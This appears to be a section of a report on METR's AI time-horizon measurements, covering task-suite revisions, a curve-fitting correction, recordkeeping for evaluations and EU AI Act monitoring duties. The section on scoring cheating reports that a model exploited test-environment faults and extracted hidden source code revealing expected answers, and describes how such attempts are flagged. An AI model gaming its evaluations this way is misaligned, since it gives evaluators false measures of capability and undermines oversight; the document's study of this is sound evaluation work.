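In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, in some cases because the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. It also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

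METR ran some models on both programs to measure the effect of the software. These are the horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not reported | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not reported | 320 |

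For Opus 4.5, the new software lowered the horizon by 19 minutes and the new tasks then raised it by 50. This split is uncertain because METR didn't report the combination of new tasks and old software, and because repeat runs vary by chance.

METR attributes the revisions mainly to the tasks and random noise, with a relatively small share due to the software. The results on the new tasks support this for three models. But on the old tasks, changing the software shifted horizons by amounts ranging from −35% for GPT-4o to +34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In paired tests of task scores, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, while the other three models showed no significant difference.

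A single offset could not have converted the old time horizons, because the change varied by model. The horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, and applying that increase to the old GPT-4 figure would have given 9.4 minutes. METR instead remeasured 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major scaffold changes, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

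For the trend since 2019, METR combined the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models, and the doubling time stayed at about 196 days. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days because older models' horizons went down and recent ones went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which means the measured quantity has changed slightly too.

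Percentage changes are also hard to compare between different parts of this scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. In that range, a small change in performance can change the horizon a lot, so GPT-4's 57% fall may reflect only a small difference in measured ability.

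#### A correction to the statistics

On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. METR (2026) explains that the program had been maximising the fit to the data minus a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve too shallow. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a shallower curve fitted to them reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The correction needed no new attempts, so the change in horizons did not come from the tasks or the evaluation software.

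The January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates the correction. Comparing it with the corrected figure of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an apparent 2.2-fold increase in the horizon. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's figure by the full 20%, the increase was 2.8-fold.

Other choices in the analysis matter more than this mistake did. METR's March post reports that Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes when only private tasks count. Replacing all of its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes also lowered its horizon, from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results are strictly better. Those few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to correct the fit for long tasks.

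The growth rate is less sensitive to some of these choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis also doesn't test the choice of tasks, and a change of tasks in January had shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth.

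#### How to score cheating

In June, METR (2026) reported three possible horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On some tasks, the model had exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies. For example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

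If METR counts these attempts as failures, which is its standard rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the informative long tasks have no data left. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. The scoring rule alone changes the result by a factor of at least 24. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

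Keeping the scoring rule fixed would not have avoided this problem. All three rules give similar horizons when models rarely cheat, but they diverge when a model cheats often. The result also depends on how well evaluators detect cheating. According to METR, suspicious attempts are found by language models, keyword searches and people, and several reviewers check the flagged ones. A new version of the flagging model could therefore change a horizon.

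#### How METR marks the breaks

The web page still shows the old series beside the new one and links to the data and code. Its log records the March 3 correction and a May 8 warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update to the task suite on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Comparing the new time horizons with earlier ones requires measuring some models on both suites, as in January.

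### What to record

METR could separate these causes because it had kept earlier results and could still run some of the older models. An operator who wants to do the same needs a record of each reading that includes:

- the versions of the system, judge, monitor, scaffold, grading code and analysis code, with all prompts and thresholds
- the machine type, and the memory, time and token limits
- the start and end time of every run, including restarts
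- the date of the last valid calibration, and the version of the reference set
- the reference scores for each item, with the human labels and the noise floor
- the raw outputs and scores, and the share of attempts excluded or re-scored
- the status of the reading: valid, provisional or restated, with the reason and the original value

A single date for an evaluation is often not enough. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because runs have to restart when the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing. If someone fixes a task halfway through, the time of each run is the only way to tell which attempts used the old version.

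The record should also distinguish the settings requested from the settings that applied. Xu and colleagues make this distinction for laboratory experiments, where the command sent to a machine may differ from what happened to the specimen. For a harness, the operator can log the memory a container actually had. For a hosted judge, the operator can record only the requested model name and any version information the provider returns. The reference scores are therefore the main evidence of what was running.

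### What official texts ask for

The review by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is not a standard, and it does not specify how to detect drift, how often to calibrate or how to restate earlier results.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems. They must follow a written plan to collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include appropriate accuracy and robustness. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

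Article 72 doesn't specify how many cases to label, how large a fall in performance should raise an alarm, or how to tell whether the system got worse or the judge changed. It also doesn't explicitly require providers to calibrate the instruments that produce their data. Providers have to put these rules into their monitoring plans themselves.
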